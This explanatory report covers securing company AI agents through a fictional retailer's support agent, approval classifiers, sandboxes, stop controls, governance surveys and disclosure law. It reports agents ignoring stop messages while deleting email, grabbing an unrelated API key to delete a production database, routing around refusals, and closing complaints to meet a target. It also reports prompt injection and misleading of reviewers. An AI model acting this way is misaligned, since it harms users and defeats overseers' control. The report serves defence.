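Using a model to approve actions avoids human fatigue but introduces other errors. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the change's history. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted and approved about 99% of real requests to leave the sandbox.

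Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These sessions are more realistic than a test with a planted command, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead Auto-review and don't expect such a reviewer ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it can miss harm inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For routine coding, though, Anthropic's data are a good argument for replacing hundreds of prompts with a sandbox and a classifier, because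 people already approve nearly every request.

OpenAI's documentation for *Auto-review* advises companies to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review, instead of training the reviewer to let them pass. An engineer at the retailer might give a coding agent a temporary folder it can write to, which would remove a whole class of review requests without widening the agent's access to anything important.

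### Reversible actions, limits and stop controls

An agent needs less approval for actions the company can undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check by the classifier, because programmers can review the edits and restore earlier versions. Cowork has a folder setting that allows reading and writing but not deletion. The support agent could mark a customer record as closed, and a separate process could delete it a month later. Disclosures need stricter rules than edits because nobody can undo a disclosure.

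A delay can make other actions reversible. If the retailer waits two hours before applying a new delivery address and notifies the customer at her existing email address, she has a chance to cancel a fraudulent change. The delay doesn't help if the order leaves the warehouse within the hour, so the software should refuse changes that late.

Spending limits protect against approvals that people give too easily. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, about a third accepted an unrequested $12 insurance policy, and about a third accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. A limit in the payment system applies even when a person clicks "allow". It should cover the total as well as each payment. If the support agent may refund up to £100 at a time, an attacker who succeeds 200 times in a day could cost the retailer £20,000. A daily limit of £1,000 would cap that day's loss at £1,000. An attacker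 could use up the daily limit to delay honest customers' refunds, but an employee can process those by hand.

A stop control has to work even when the model ignores instructions to stop. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a Meta researcher's email in bulk. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ended the process. A model receives a "stop" message as more text, which it may not follow, but ending the process or revoking the agent's token will work however the model responds. Cowork gives each session a token that can be revoked without cutting off the user's own access. The retailer would also need to cancel any emails or refunds already queued in other systems, since those can go out after the agent has stopped.

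Some safeguards should stop an agent automatically. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security says that an agent refused without explanation tries another way to reach the same goal. He gets better results by explaining why an action is banned. Claude Code's auto mode also gives the agent a reason, but it stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

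### Dividing up the support agent's work

The retailer can now decide how to treat each of the support agent's actions. It might choose the following rules.

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Open an attachment or convert a file | Sandbox with no network access and no credentials |
| Send order details | Software permits only the email address on file |
| Change a delivery address | Customer signs in and confirms; a delay and a notice follow |
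| Refund up to £100 to the original card | No approval needed within the daily total |
| Issue a larger refund | Employee approves the exact order and amount |
| Replace an account's login email | Impossible for the agent |
| Export the customer list, delete records or change its own permissions | Impossible for the agent |

The customer, rather than an employee, confirms a change of delivery address. If Ana, the supervisor, had to approve the change, she would see the same email as the agent and could not tell any better whether an impostor had sent it, so her approval would delay the change without helping to verify it. She can judge a large refund more reliably because the company's own records show what the customer bought, how much the customer paid and whether the parcel arrived.

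Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* suggests that a confirmation should cover one exact request, work once and expire if unused. A different order or address would need a new confirmation. For risky actions, the person should confirm with something the agent can't supply, such as a passkey, a cryptographic credential that they unlock on their own device. ServiceNow's confirmation step did not require such proof.

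The agent cannot change a login email because one mistake can give a stranger the whole account. The retailer can send these requests to trained staff who check the customer's identity separately, although that will be slower.

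## Company policies and their enforcement

A retailer's rules for its support agent protect customers only if software enforces them. According to one autumn 2026 survey, nearly all large companies that use AI have a written policy on agents' access to data, but only about half check agents' actions against it in real time. Companies that sell products to fix such problems paid for most surveys of this kind, so the figures need careful reading.

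### What the surveys asked

Delinea (2026), an access-control software company, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 staff that already used AI. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

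Illumio, which sells software for containing intruders inside a network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% said their organisations now let AI decide and act in cases that required a person's approval a year earlier. This isn't necessarily reckless, because Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people approve nearly everything anyway, and the figure doesn't distinguish between sorting mail and changing a live database.

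Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for that software at US and UK organisations with 500 or more employees. Only 43% had completed a thorough permissions review before deploying AI tools such as Copilot, according to *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026). The headline slightly overstates the finding, because some of the others had done a partial review.

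Cequence Security, which protects applications and agents, reports a similar survey of IT and security leaders in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026). In all four surveys, respondents were more positive about their policies or their general oversight than about specific controls.

| Survey | General claim | Specific control |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea | 99.7% have a formal policy on the data AI may access | About 51% check access against the policy in real time |
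| Illumio | 84% can see how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Syskit | 91% are confident they know which agents are active and what they can reach | 22% have a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Cequence Security | 94% are confident their agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents only the access they need |

The two policy figures in the table, 99.7% and 22%, are hard to reconcile, since both surveys included large US and UK organisations. The gap may largely reflect what counted as a policy. Syskit asked specifically about agents, while Delinea's respondents may have counted a general AI policy. In a Darktrace survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, 37% reported a formal policy for deploying AI securely, according to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent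 risks*.

Survey wording can also make practice look worse than it is. A company that can audit 95% of its agents' actions must answer no when asked whether it can audit "every" action. Delinea's headline finding is that an AI tool exceeded its intended access at 87% of organisations in the past year, but that figure includes suspected cases. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports that about three-quarters of the respondents in that 87% had confirmed a case.

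Independent figures are scarce. The Cloud Security Alliance, which is not a single vendor, reported similar results, with only 8% of its respondents saying their agents never exceeded their permissions. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, surveyed 3,235 respondents in August and September 2025, and 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents, according to TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges*. None of these organisations inspected the companies' systems to check the answers.

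Security leaders' admissions that controls are missing are still more believable than their assurances, because they have little reason to invent such gaps. Public cases such as PixelLeak also show the same weaknesses. Many large companies probably can't enforce their rules for agents, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

### Finding the agent and its owner

These weaknesses matter most after something has gone wrong. Suppose the fictional retailer has written its new rules but not yet changed its software. On Monday, a customer reports that a stranger took over her account on Friday night. Carla, who investigates for the retailer's security team, finds one relevant line in the customer database's log:

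```
2026-11-13 23:14:07  support-service  UPDATE customer 4711  login_email
```

The line identifies the shared service account but not the program that used it. Carla needs an inventory of the company's agents and the credentials each one holds. Without it, she has to ask every department and search the servers for copies of the account's credential. If she misses an agent, she may blame the wrong program and leave the responsible one running.

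More than half of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey reported having between one and 100 agents without official approval. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

A spreadsheet of agents soon goes out of date. A registry works better if the database checks it and refuses unlisted agents, because anyone who relies on one then has a reason to register it. Someone still has to keep the registry accurate. Cequence Security found that 49% of companies that restrict MCP connections to an approved list had a dedicated team regularly maintaining and auditing that list.

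Carla eventually traces the change to the support agent. She needs to know whether anyone meant the agent to change login emails, and who is allowed to switch it off during the busiest month of the year. The engineer who connected it has left, and the support team assumes IT is responsible for it.

Only 15% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Delinea (2026) also surveyed 1,000 senior finance leaders and finance technology leaders in the US and UK. Only 22% had a single named owner for every application, recorded in one system, and some reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. The retailer could prevent this by suspending an agent's access when its owner leaves, until someone else agrees to take over the agent.

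### Access that nobody approved or removed

Carla then discovers that Ben, the trainee, connected an AI assistant to the support mailbox in October to clear a backlog. He clicked through a consent screen and told no one. The assistant has been reading customers' messages for weeks, so it may have leaked details that helped the stranger impersonate the customer. The developer keeps the assistant's activity records on its own servers, and the retailer has no contract that entitles Carla to see them.

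Ben's behaviour is common. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed the required approval process for using AI. According to Clubic, 34% of IT leaders said that the most recent AI access at their organisation had come through a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval.

Some employees may not know the rules. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 65% of executives considered their AI policies very clear, while 57% of knowledge workers called their company's policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Other employees know the rules but can't wait for approval. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some organisations still used approval processes designed for six-month projects. Some teams stop asking for permission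 when they have to wait a month to run a two-week experiment.

The retailer could block every connection that IT hasn't approved. That would have stopped Ben's assistant, but it might also have led him to copy customers' messages into a chatbot on his phone, where Carla would be even less likely to find them. The block would work better if IT also decided on low-risk requests the same day.

Carla also has to rule out a refund agent that the retailer tested in the spring and abandoned, because its key to the customer database still works. Anyone who copied the key could have made Friday's change. Cequence Security found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many had left working credentials behind.

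An agent can find and use credentials unrelated to its task. According to Clubic, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had encountered a credentials error in a test environment, then found and used an unrelated API key.

Companies often leave access in place because they fear breaking something useful. In an earlier survey, Delinea (2026) found that 59% of organisations had no viable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other programs. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies plan to tighten permissions once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes". If credentials expire by default, somebody has to act to keep the access rather than to remove it. Revoking a credential may not be enough in an emergency, however, because a session that is already open can continue.

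### Logs that name the wrong actor

Carla's log line doesn't show whose request the agent was carrying out. If the agent had used Ana's login, the line would have named Ana instead. In half of cases, companies let an agent act with the rights of whoever launched it, according to a survey reported by Clubic. Only 36% of the IT leaders surveyed could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

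To reconstruct the takeover, Carla would need a record more like this:

```
time         2026-11-13 23:14:07
agent        support-agent, version 12
acting for   unknown sender, not signed in
trigger      message 88213
action       replace login email, customer 4711
permission   support-service account, granted 2024-03-04
approved by  nobody
```

Carla can use the record to distinguish the agent from the person it acted for and to find the email that started the task. She can then search for other messages from the same sender and other accounts the agent changed. The record also shows that the permission was at fault as well as the email, since the software allowed an unidentified sender to trigger an account change without approval.

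Even this record can't prove why the model acted. It shows that the model read message 88213 before making the change, but not whether any sentence in the message led to the change, or which one. In Delinea's earlier survey, 80% of organisations said they couldn't always understand why an automated account had taken a privileged action. Storing the agent's full context would help, but it would also create a second copy of customers' messages for the retailer to protect. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common obstacle to detecting insider incidents, at 46%.

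When records are missing, companies take longer to detect a problem and are less certain about what happened. Delinea found that 55% of organisations took at least a day to notice that an agent had exceeded its access. At the retailer, the customer was the first to notice that an impostor had taken her account, two days after it happened.

### The guidance from CISA and its allies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the most detailed official advice on these problems. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The advice is not legally binding. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

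| Risk | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone else takes over its access | The service account can change every customer's record |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the agent up insecurely | Software checks permissions only when the agent starts |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent closes complaints without solving them to meet a target |
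| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | The support agent trusts wrong answers from an address checker |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who answers for it | The log names only the service account |

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent much like the retailer's sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Better separation between the agents would have contained the damage, even with the faulty permission check.

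Several recommendations answer Carla's questions. Each agent should have its own identity, which NIST's tenets also require. Each should also be listed in a trusted registry, and staff should regularly compare that registry with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the registry and check authorisation at every request. Agents should be unable to alter their logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log.

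The agencies advise companies to give agents little access and autonomy at first, extend both gradually and cut them back after failures. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Company policies should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risks.

The agencies' boldest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A strict reading would rule out the retailer's agent, which handles home addresses and can change accounts. It would also rule out many products already in use, so many companies will probably ignore the recommendation. The agencies also suggest asking whether the company could eliminate a repetitive task instead of automating it.

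The retailer could apply the advice to each action instead of to the whole agent. Under the guidance, companies should classify actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether anyone can reverse them. Answering questions about opening hours would be low-risk, but changing a login email would not. This interpretation is more practical, but it requires software that keeps the actions separate, which many companies don't yet have.

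### Do agents need rules of their own?

The guidance supports both sides of a wider disagreement. It describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and recommends that companies manage them within their existing security frameworks. It also warns that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents.

Those who favour ordinary governance can point to Carla's investigation. Shared accounts, missing owners, unapproved software and forgotten credentials were problems for companies long before language models, and each has a known remedy. A separate AI rulebook, with its own committee, could take months to write while the shared service account stayed in use. Adnan Masood of the consultancy UST told TechTarget that companies should write policies for agents as they would for human workers. In this view, a company has done most of what it needs to do once it gives an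 agent its own account, removes unused access and reads the agent's logs.

Poireault reports that 35% of Syskit's survey respondents said former employees' Microsoft 365 files were still available to active users, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Copilot makes such files easier to find, but people had already shared them too widely. Correcting the permissions would protect the files from curious colleagues as well as from agents.

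Ordinary access rules can protect data from agents only if companies enforce them, and some don't. In the Delinea survey of finance leaders, 95% were confident that their access controls would satisfy an external auditor, yet 26% had audit findings that recurred in consecutive years and 25% had findings that had stayed open for three years or more. A company that hasn't fixed problems with its employees' access in three years is unlikely to keep up with agents, which it can create in minutes.

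Supporters of separate rules for agents argue that ordinary governance depends on knowing what a program will do. Jeff Pollard of Forrester told TechTarget that agents are the first widely deployed software with a goal and the ability to pursue it without explicit instructions. In a normal access review, a company checks whether an account needs each of its permissions. An AI support agent that needs permission to change delivery addresses would pass, even though it could change the wrong address or act on a request from the wrong person. A rule for agents would therefore have to apply to each action.

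Comparing agents with employees also has limits. Markovic reports that AWS advises companies to treat an agent's early use like a new hire's probation and to expand its autonomy once it proves reliable. But a good record is weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. The developer can replace the model overnight, the same request can produce a different action the next day, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent. A company therefore needs to test an agent again whenever its model, tools or instructions change, which few rules for human staff would require.

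The case for ordinary governance is stronger as a guide to what companies should do first. Four of Carla's five obstacles would have existed with a conventional program, and even the fifth, the uninformative log, was partly the result of a shared account. But even if the retailer had enforced its old rules, its agent would still have been allowed to change accounts and would still have taken instructions from strangers. The retailer can address this by adding a few rules to its existing security policy, covering checks on each action, tests after each change and a record of what the model had read.

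### Who answers for the agent

A company can't pass responsibility to its software. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages. That case involved a chatbot's false statement rather than an agent's action, but the retailer should expect a similar claim from a customer whose account its agent gave to someone else. The retailer may have a claim against the agent's developer, depending on their contract and the cause of the failure.

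Who inside the company should be accountable for an agent's failures is less clear. In the Trellix survey, reported by Help Net Security, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, and 69% worried about personal liability. A security chief who didn't choose to let an agent change accounts can't fairly weigh the time the agent saves against the fraud it allows, but many people expect the security chief to be accountable because the failure looks like a security one.

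Nandakumara proposes that the business leader who approved the agent's use be responsible for the outcome, and that the security chief be responsible for the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. He told Zorz that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. His employer sells to security chiefs, who would welcome this arrangement, but it does leave the decision to the person who benefits from the agent and can choose not to use one.

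At the retailer, the head of customer service would be responsible for the decision to let the agent change accounts. The security chief would be responsible for the shared service account and the poor log, unless the head of customer service had overruled a warning about them. Ana would be responsible for the tasks she gives the agent, but not for permissions she couldn't see. Ben broke a rule, though his manager would share the blame if she had told him to clear the backlog by any means.

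Naming an owner for an agent does little good if the owner has no power over it. For example, a head of customer service who owns an agent needs a readable list of what it may do, a report of what it has done and the right to reject new permissions. She also needs someone on duty outside working hours who can switch the agent off.

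## What developers publish about their agents

The retailer's head of customer service can ask her own staff what the support agent is allowed to do, but she needs information from its developer to learn how it behaves when it reads a hostile email. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had published, and more than half of its entries on safety were empty.

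### How the Index works

The researchers used language models to search for candidates and found 95 products. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, work with little setup and handle general tasks. It also needed a sign of influence, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. These rules excluded both agents that companies build for internal use and specialist tools such as GitHub Copilot. Of the 30 agents they selected, 13 are enterprise platforms, 12 are chat applications with tools, and 5 mainly operate a browser or device.

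For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in total, on matters such as who owns the developer and which actions need approval. Eight of the fields concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing
- the kinds of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of its own safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- a programme for reporting vulnerabilities
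- known incidents

The Index uses only information that was public by 31 December 2025. Its researchers read documentation and tried demos but did not test how any agent behaved. The Index therefore measures disclosure, and an agent with a full set of entries could still be easy to attack. The entry "None found" means the researchers searched and found nothing, while "None" means they confirmed that something was absent.

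On 12 December 2025, the researchers sent developers their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% of developers responded, and they commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. The deadline fell just after the Christmas and New Year holidays, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that it had nothing to add.

### What was missing

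Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety fields for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Enterprise platforms, the type a company is most likely to connect to its customer records, had the largest share of missing entries.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
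| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |

The total slightly overstates the problem because an empty field for known incidents may mean that there were none. Eight agents had a known incident or a reported security concern, so up to 22 of the 135 gaps could mean that there was nothing to report. Even without the incident field, at least 113 of the other 210 entries (54%) were empty.

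The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three agents (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about such testing for another 23. They don't explain how they classified the other four.

Developers documented sandboxing for nine agents, most of them coding tools or browser agents. Developers of seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that a client company could set up, but no sandboxing or other containment. Those guardrails would protect the retailer's customers only if its staff had chosen and configured them.

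The gaps also include controls that Carla, the retailer's investigator, would need after an incident. Four agents that can run on their own had no documented way to stop them. The public documentation for many enterprise platforms did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

Some developers publish much more than others. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had it in only one. Large AI companies generally reported the most, perhaps partly because they can afford teams to run the tests and write up the results. Developers also seem more willing to publish good capability results than safety evaluations. They had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, often without any safety evaluation.

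The totals differ between versions of the study. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the current version of the paper gives 227. The press release also ranked browser agents as the least transparent type, at 64%, just ahead of enterprise agents at 63%. The current version reverses that order, but the ranking means little because there are only five browser agents and a single entry changes their percentage by 2.5 points. The counts for internal results and third-party testing did not change.

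### Four agent system cards, or two?

Staufer and colleagues write that only four agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they write that only two do, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The sample entry for Claude Code suggests one reason for the discrepancy. Its fields on evaluated risks, internal results and outside testing all refer to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card does include evidence about the model acting as an agent, in a section on misuse of agents and in Gray Swan's tests of tool use. But the researchers exclude evaluations of a model alone unless they are put in proper context. A strict reading of that rule might not count this as a card for Claude Code, which would bring the total below four.

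Both numbers are low given how autonomous these products are. The AI Agent Index classes 13 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and of those, only the same four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

### What a model's system card leaves out

Suppose the developer builds the retailer's support agent on a large laboratory's model and sends the retailer a link to that model's system card. The card may report how often the model followed hostile instructions in the laboratory's tests. But the head of customer service has other questions, and most of the answers depend on software and settings that the laboratory has never seen.

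| Her question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Will the model follow an instruction hidden in an email? | The model, the developer's instructions to it and any added filters |
| Can a stranger get a login email changed? | The account-change tool and the checks behind it |
| How many customers' records could one attack expose? | The credentials the retailer gave the agent |
| Can a hostile message affect next week's work? | What the agent stores in its memory and who can write to it |
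| Can the agent send data out of the company? | Its connectors and the program that displays its answers |
| Will anyone notice? | The logs and the people who read them |

The model's card helps only with the first question, and only partly, because an attack rate measured on coding or browsing tasks is a poor guide to the rate for an agent that handles a support mailbox.

The earlier incidents show that security also depends on the parts of the system outside the model. EchoLeak relied on a gap in a link filter and a Teams service that would fetch any address. ServiceNow's flaw came from a shared secret and an example agent with excessive powers. Even an accurate system card for either model would not have covered these weaknesses. Leon Staufer said more generally in the Cambridge press release that critical behaviours "emerge from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself".

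Memory is particularly easy to overlook. A laboratory may start every test with an empty context, but a support agent might save a note that a customer prefers a new email address. If an impostor supplied that address, the attack could succeed days later in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with the model. Almost all the Index's agents from outside China use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators can learn something about many products by testing a few models. A weak result is a good reason for concern about every agent built on that model, but a strong result is less informative because a developer can undo the benefit with one badly designed tool. Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms also let customers choose between models, and a card for one model doesn't describe an agent that now runs on another.

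A system card for the agent itself would cover the developer's tools, filters and default permissions, but it couldn't cover the retailer's shared service account.

Staufer made a similar point in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), saying that evaluations need to fit the context in which people use an agent, which is "very hard to do". The developer can publish results for a stated configuration, but the retailer has to test the configuration it uses.

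Some laboratories have published more since the Index closed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests in realistic office software, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without the filters it uses in products. Anthropic has also published the error rate of the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions. Such results are closer to a test of an agent than a chatbot evaluation is, so the Index's count of four shouldn't be read as describing late 2026. But these figures come from companies that already disclosed the most, and they describe those companies' own setups.

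### The HubSpot case

HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. Businesses build its Breeze agents by filling in templates instead of writing code, and the agents can start automatically when a record changes. Their actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

Staufer and colleagues chose HubSpot's Breeze as their example of an enterprise platform. They found that HubSpot listed compliance with SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA, used a protective layer called PurpleLlama, and had hired PacketLabs for a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They found no account of the test's methods or results, so a buyer couldn't tell whether PacketLabs had sent the agents hostile messages or only examined the website around them.

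Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* gives a different account, reporting that PacketLabs found low overall risk but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. It cites HubSpot's model cards and the Index's own online entry. If Adversa is right, part of the result was public. Adversa is a security vendor, and its page gives two different overall scores for Breeze, so its account needs checking against the original report. Even if the account is accurate, "low overall risk" means little unless readers know what the testers tried.

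The two sources also disagree about how far the agents can reach. Staufer and colleagues write that Breeze works mainly on internal databases and that this creates a natural sandbox. Adversa argues that the default setup has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because agents can read strangers' messages, see customer records and send replies. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* supports Adversa on this point, since it lists one agent that resolves customers' support tickets and another that carries out sales outreach, and both jobs involve communicating with outsiders.

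The same page matches the security controls for 14 agents to three published frameworks, one from NIST and two from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It lists the same three frameworks for an agent that suggests blog topics as for one that talks to customers. HubSpot's *Content Generation* names two of the controls: the model's supplier keeps no data and does not train on customers' data. Both are useful privacy promises, but neither prevents an agent from sending one customer's record to another customer.

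Outsiders can fill some gaps by testing a product themselves. The software review site G2 reports in *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 customer-service tasks over four runs and scored 69% for following policy. A language model judged whether the agent followed policy, and the tasks did not test security, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the agent resists attack.

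### What security certifications show

Certificates and audit reports are much more common than agent evaluations. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. Buyers often see the same three certificates or reports, each of which covers different things.

| Standard | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
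| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls for security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | How often an attack on the agent succeeds |
| ISO 27001 | The company's system for managing information-security risks | Whether a particular agent is safe to connect to customer records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing its development or use of AI | Whether a particular agent passes any safety test |

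Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report is stronger evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might check whether the company removed former employees' accounts on time.

The two ISO standards concern management. To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls, and review and improve them. ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to AI and includes assessing the effects of AI systems on people. An auditor who confirms that a company has a process for deciding which risks to accept doesn't have to agree that its agent is safe.

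Scope matters for all three. A company might hold a valid certificate for its main platform that doesn't cover an agent it launched last month. The company's own commitments also affect what auditors check. A public report on HubSpot under a European code of conduct for cloud services (EU Cloud CoC, 2025) refers to objectives based on HubSpot's promises to customers, its own standards and the law. If a company has never promised that its agent will resist hostile emails, an audit against its promises may not check this.

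These audits are still worth having. The Salesloft Drift intruders used stolen tokens, and security audits commonly cover controls on stored credentials, access and logging. A good Type II report should give the retailer some reassurance about that kind of theft, although it can't rule it out. It offers much less reassurance about an impostor who persuades a correctly functioning agent to change an account.

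### What companies may share privately

A search of public documents can miss much of what developers tell customers. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports under confidentiality terms because the reports describe their controls in detail. Salesforce's compliance portal, which has a login, lists a *Model Card* for HyperClassifier, a model used by Agentforce agents and other Salesforce products. A large customer might also get a penetration-test report or be allowed to run its own test.

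Developers may have safeguards that they haven't described publicly. Salesforce has described how its staff used prompt injection to test an early version of what became Agentforce, and other developers may have done similar work without writing about it. The Salesforce tests concentrated on direct injection, so a buyer whose agent reads email would also need to ask about indirect injection.

Developers have good reason to keep some details private, since a report on an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. That reason applies more to the attack itself than to the scope of the test or the overall success rate, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

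Responsibility for testing is also divided. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as shared between developers, deployers, tool suppliers and users, which is a fair reason not to expect HubSpot to vouch for every agent its customers build. But these parties need to share information if they are to share responsibility. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't foresee every use and the deployer can't inspect the model's behaviour.

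Before buying, the retailer could ask which product and model version each report covers, whether testers planted hostile text in emails and records, which tools the agent had at the time, and what has changed since. A bank can make the answers a condition of a large contract, but a small retailer may receive only a certificate and a link to a web page. The retailer's customers, whose addresses the agent reads, usually have no contract with the developer that would let them ask.

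## Should disclosure be required?

The retailer's customers learn only what the developer and the retailer choose, or are required, to tell them about the support agent. A customer who emails the support address may want to know that software will read her message and can act on it. The customer who lost her account in November needs to know what the stranger saw. The head of customer service wanted test results before she bought the agent. The law treats these three kinds of disclosure separately. It requires much more disclosure after an incident than before a sale, and almost none of what it requires concerns an agent's permissions.

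### What developers must tell buyers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give technical documentation to companies that build products on it. If a retailer uses a support agent that another company built on such a model, the agent's developer is entitled to the documentation, but the retailer isn't. The documentation also doesn't cover the agent's connection to the retailer's customer database, because it describes only the model.

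The Act requires more disclosure for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Their developers will have to give deployers instructions covering accuracy, known risks and protection against attack. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. An agent that changes delivery addresses and issues refunds would probably not be high-risk, because the categories depend mainly on a system's purpose rather than on how much data it can access.

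California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a report when they release a new model. The largest developers must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. A company that builds a support agent on someone else's model will usually fall outside both laws, and the harm from an agent that gives strangers access to customers' accounts is far below the laws' threshold for a catastrophe.

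Data protection law comes closest to what the head of customer service needs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, a developer that hosts the agent and handles customers' data for the retailer is a "processor". The developer's contract with the retailer must state what kinds of personal data the developer handles and why. The developer must also give the retailer the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits. A determined retailer could use these rights to ask which records the agent can read and how the developer protects its tokens. But the developer doesn't have to publish the answers, and the law sets no standard test for prompt injection.

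### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Customers could mistake the retailer's agent for a person because it writes fluent emails signed "the support team", so those in the EU should get a notice. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

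A customer who is told only that AI wrote the reply can't know whether the same system can change her account. A better notice would add that the agent can change her delivery address once she has signed in, and explain how to reach a person.

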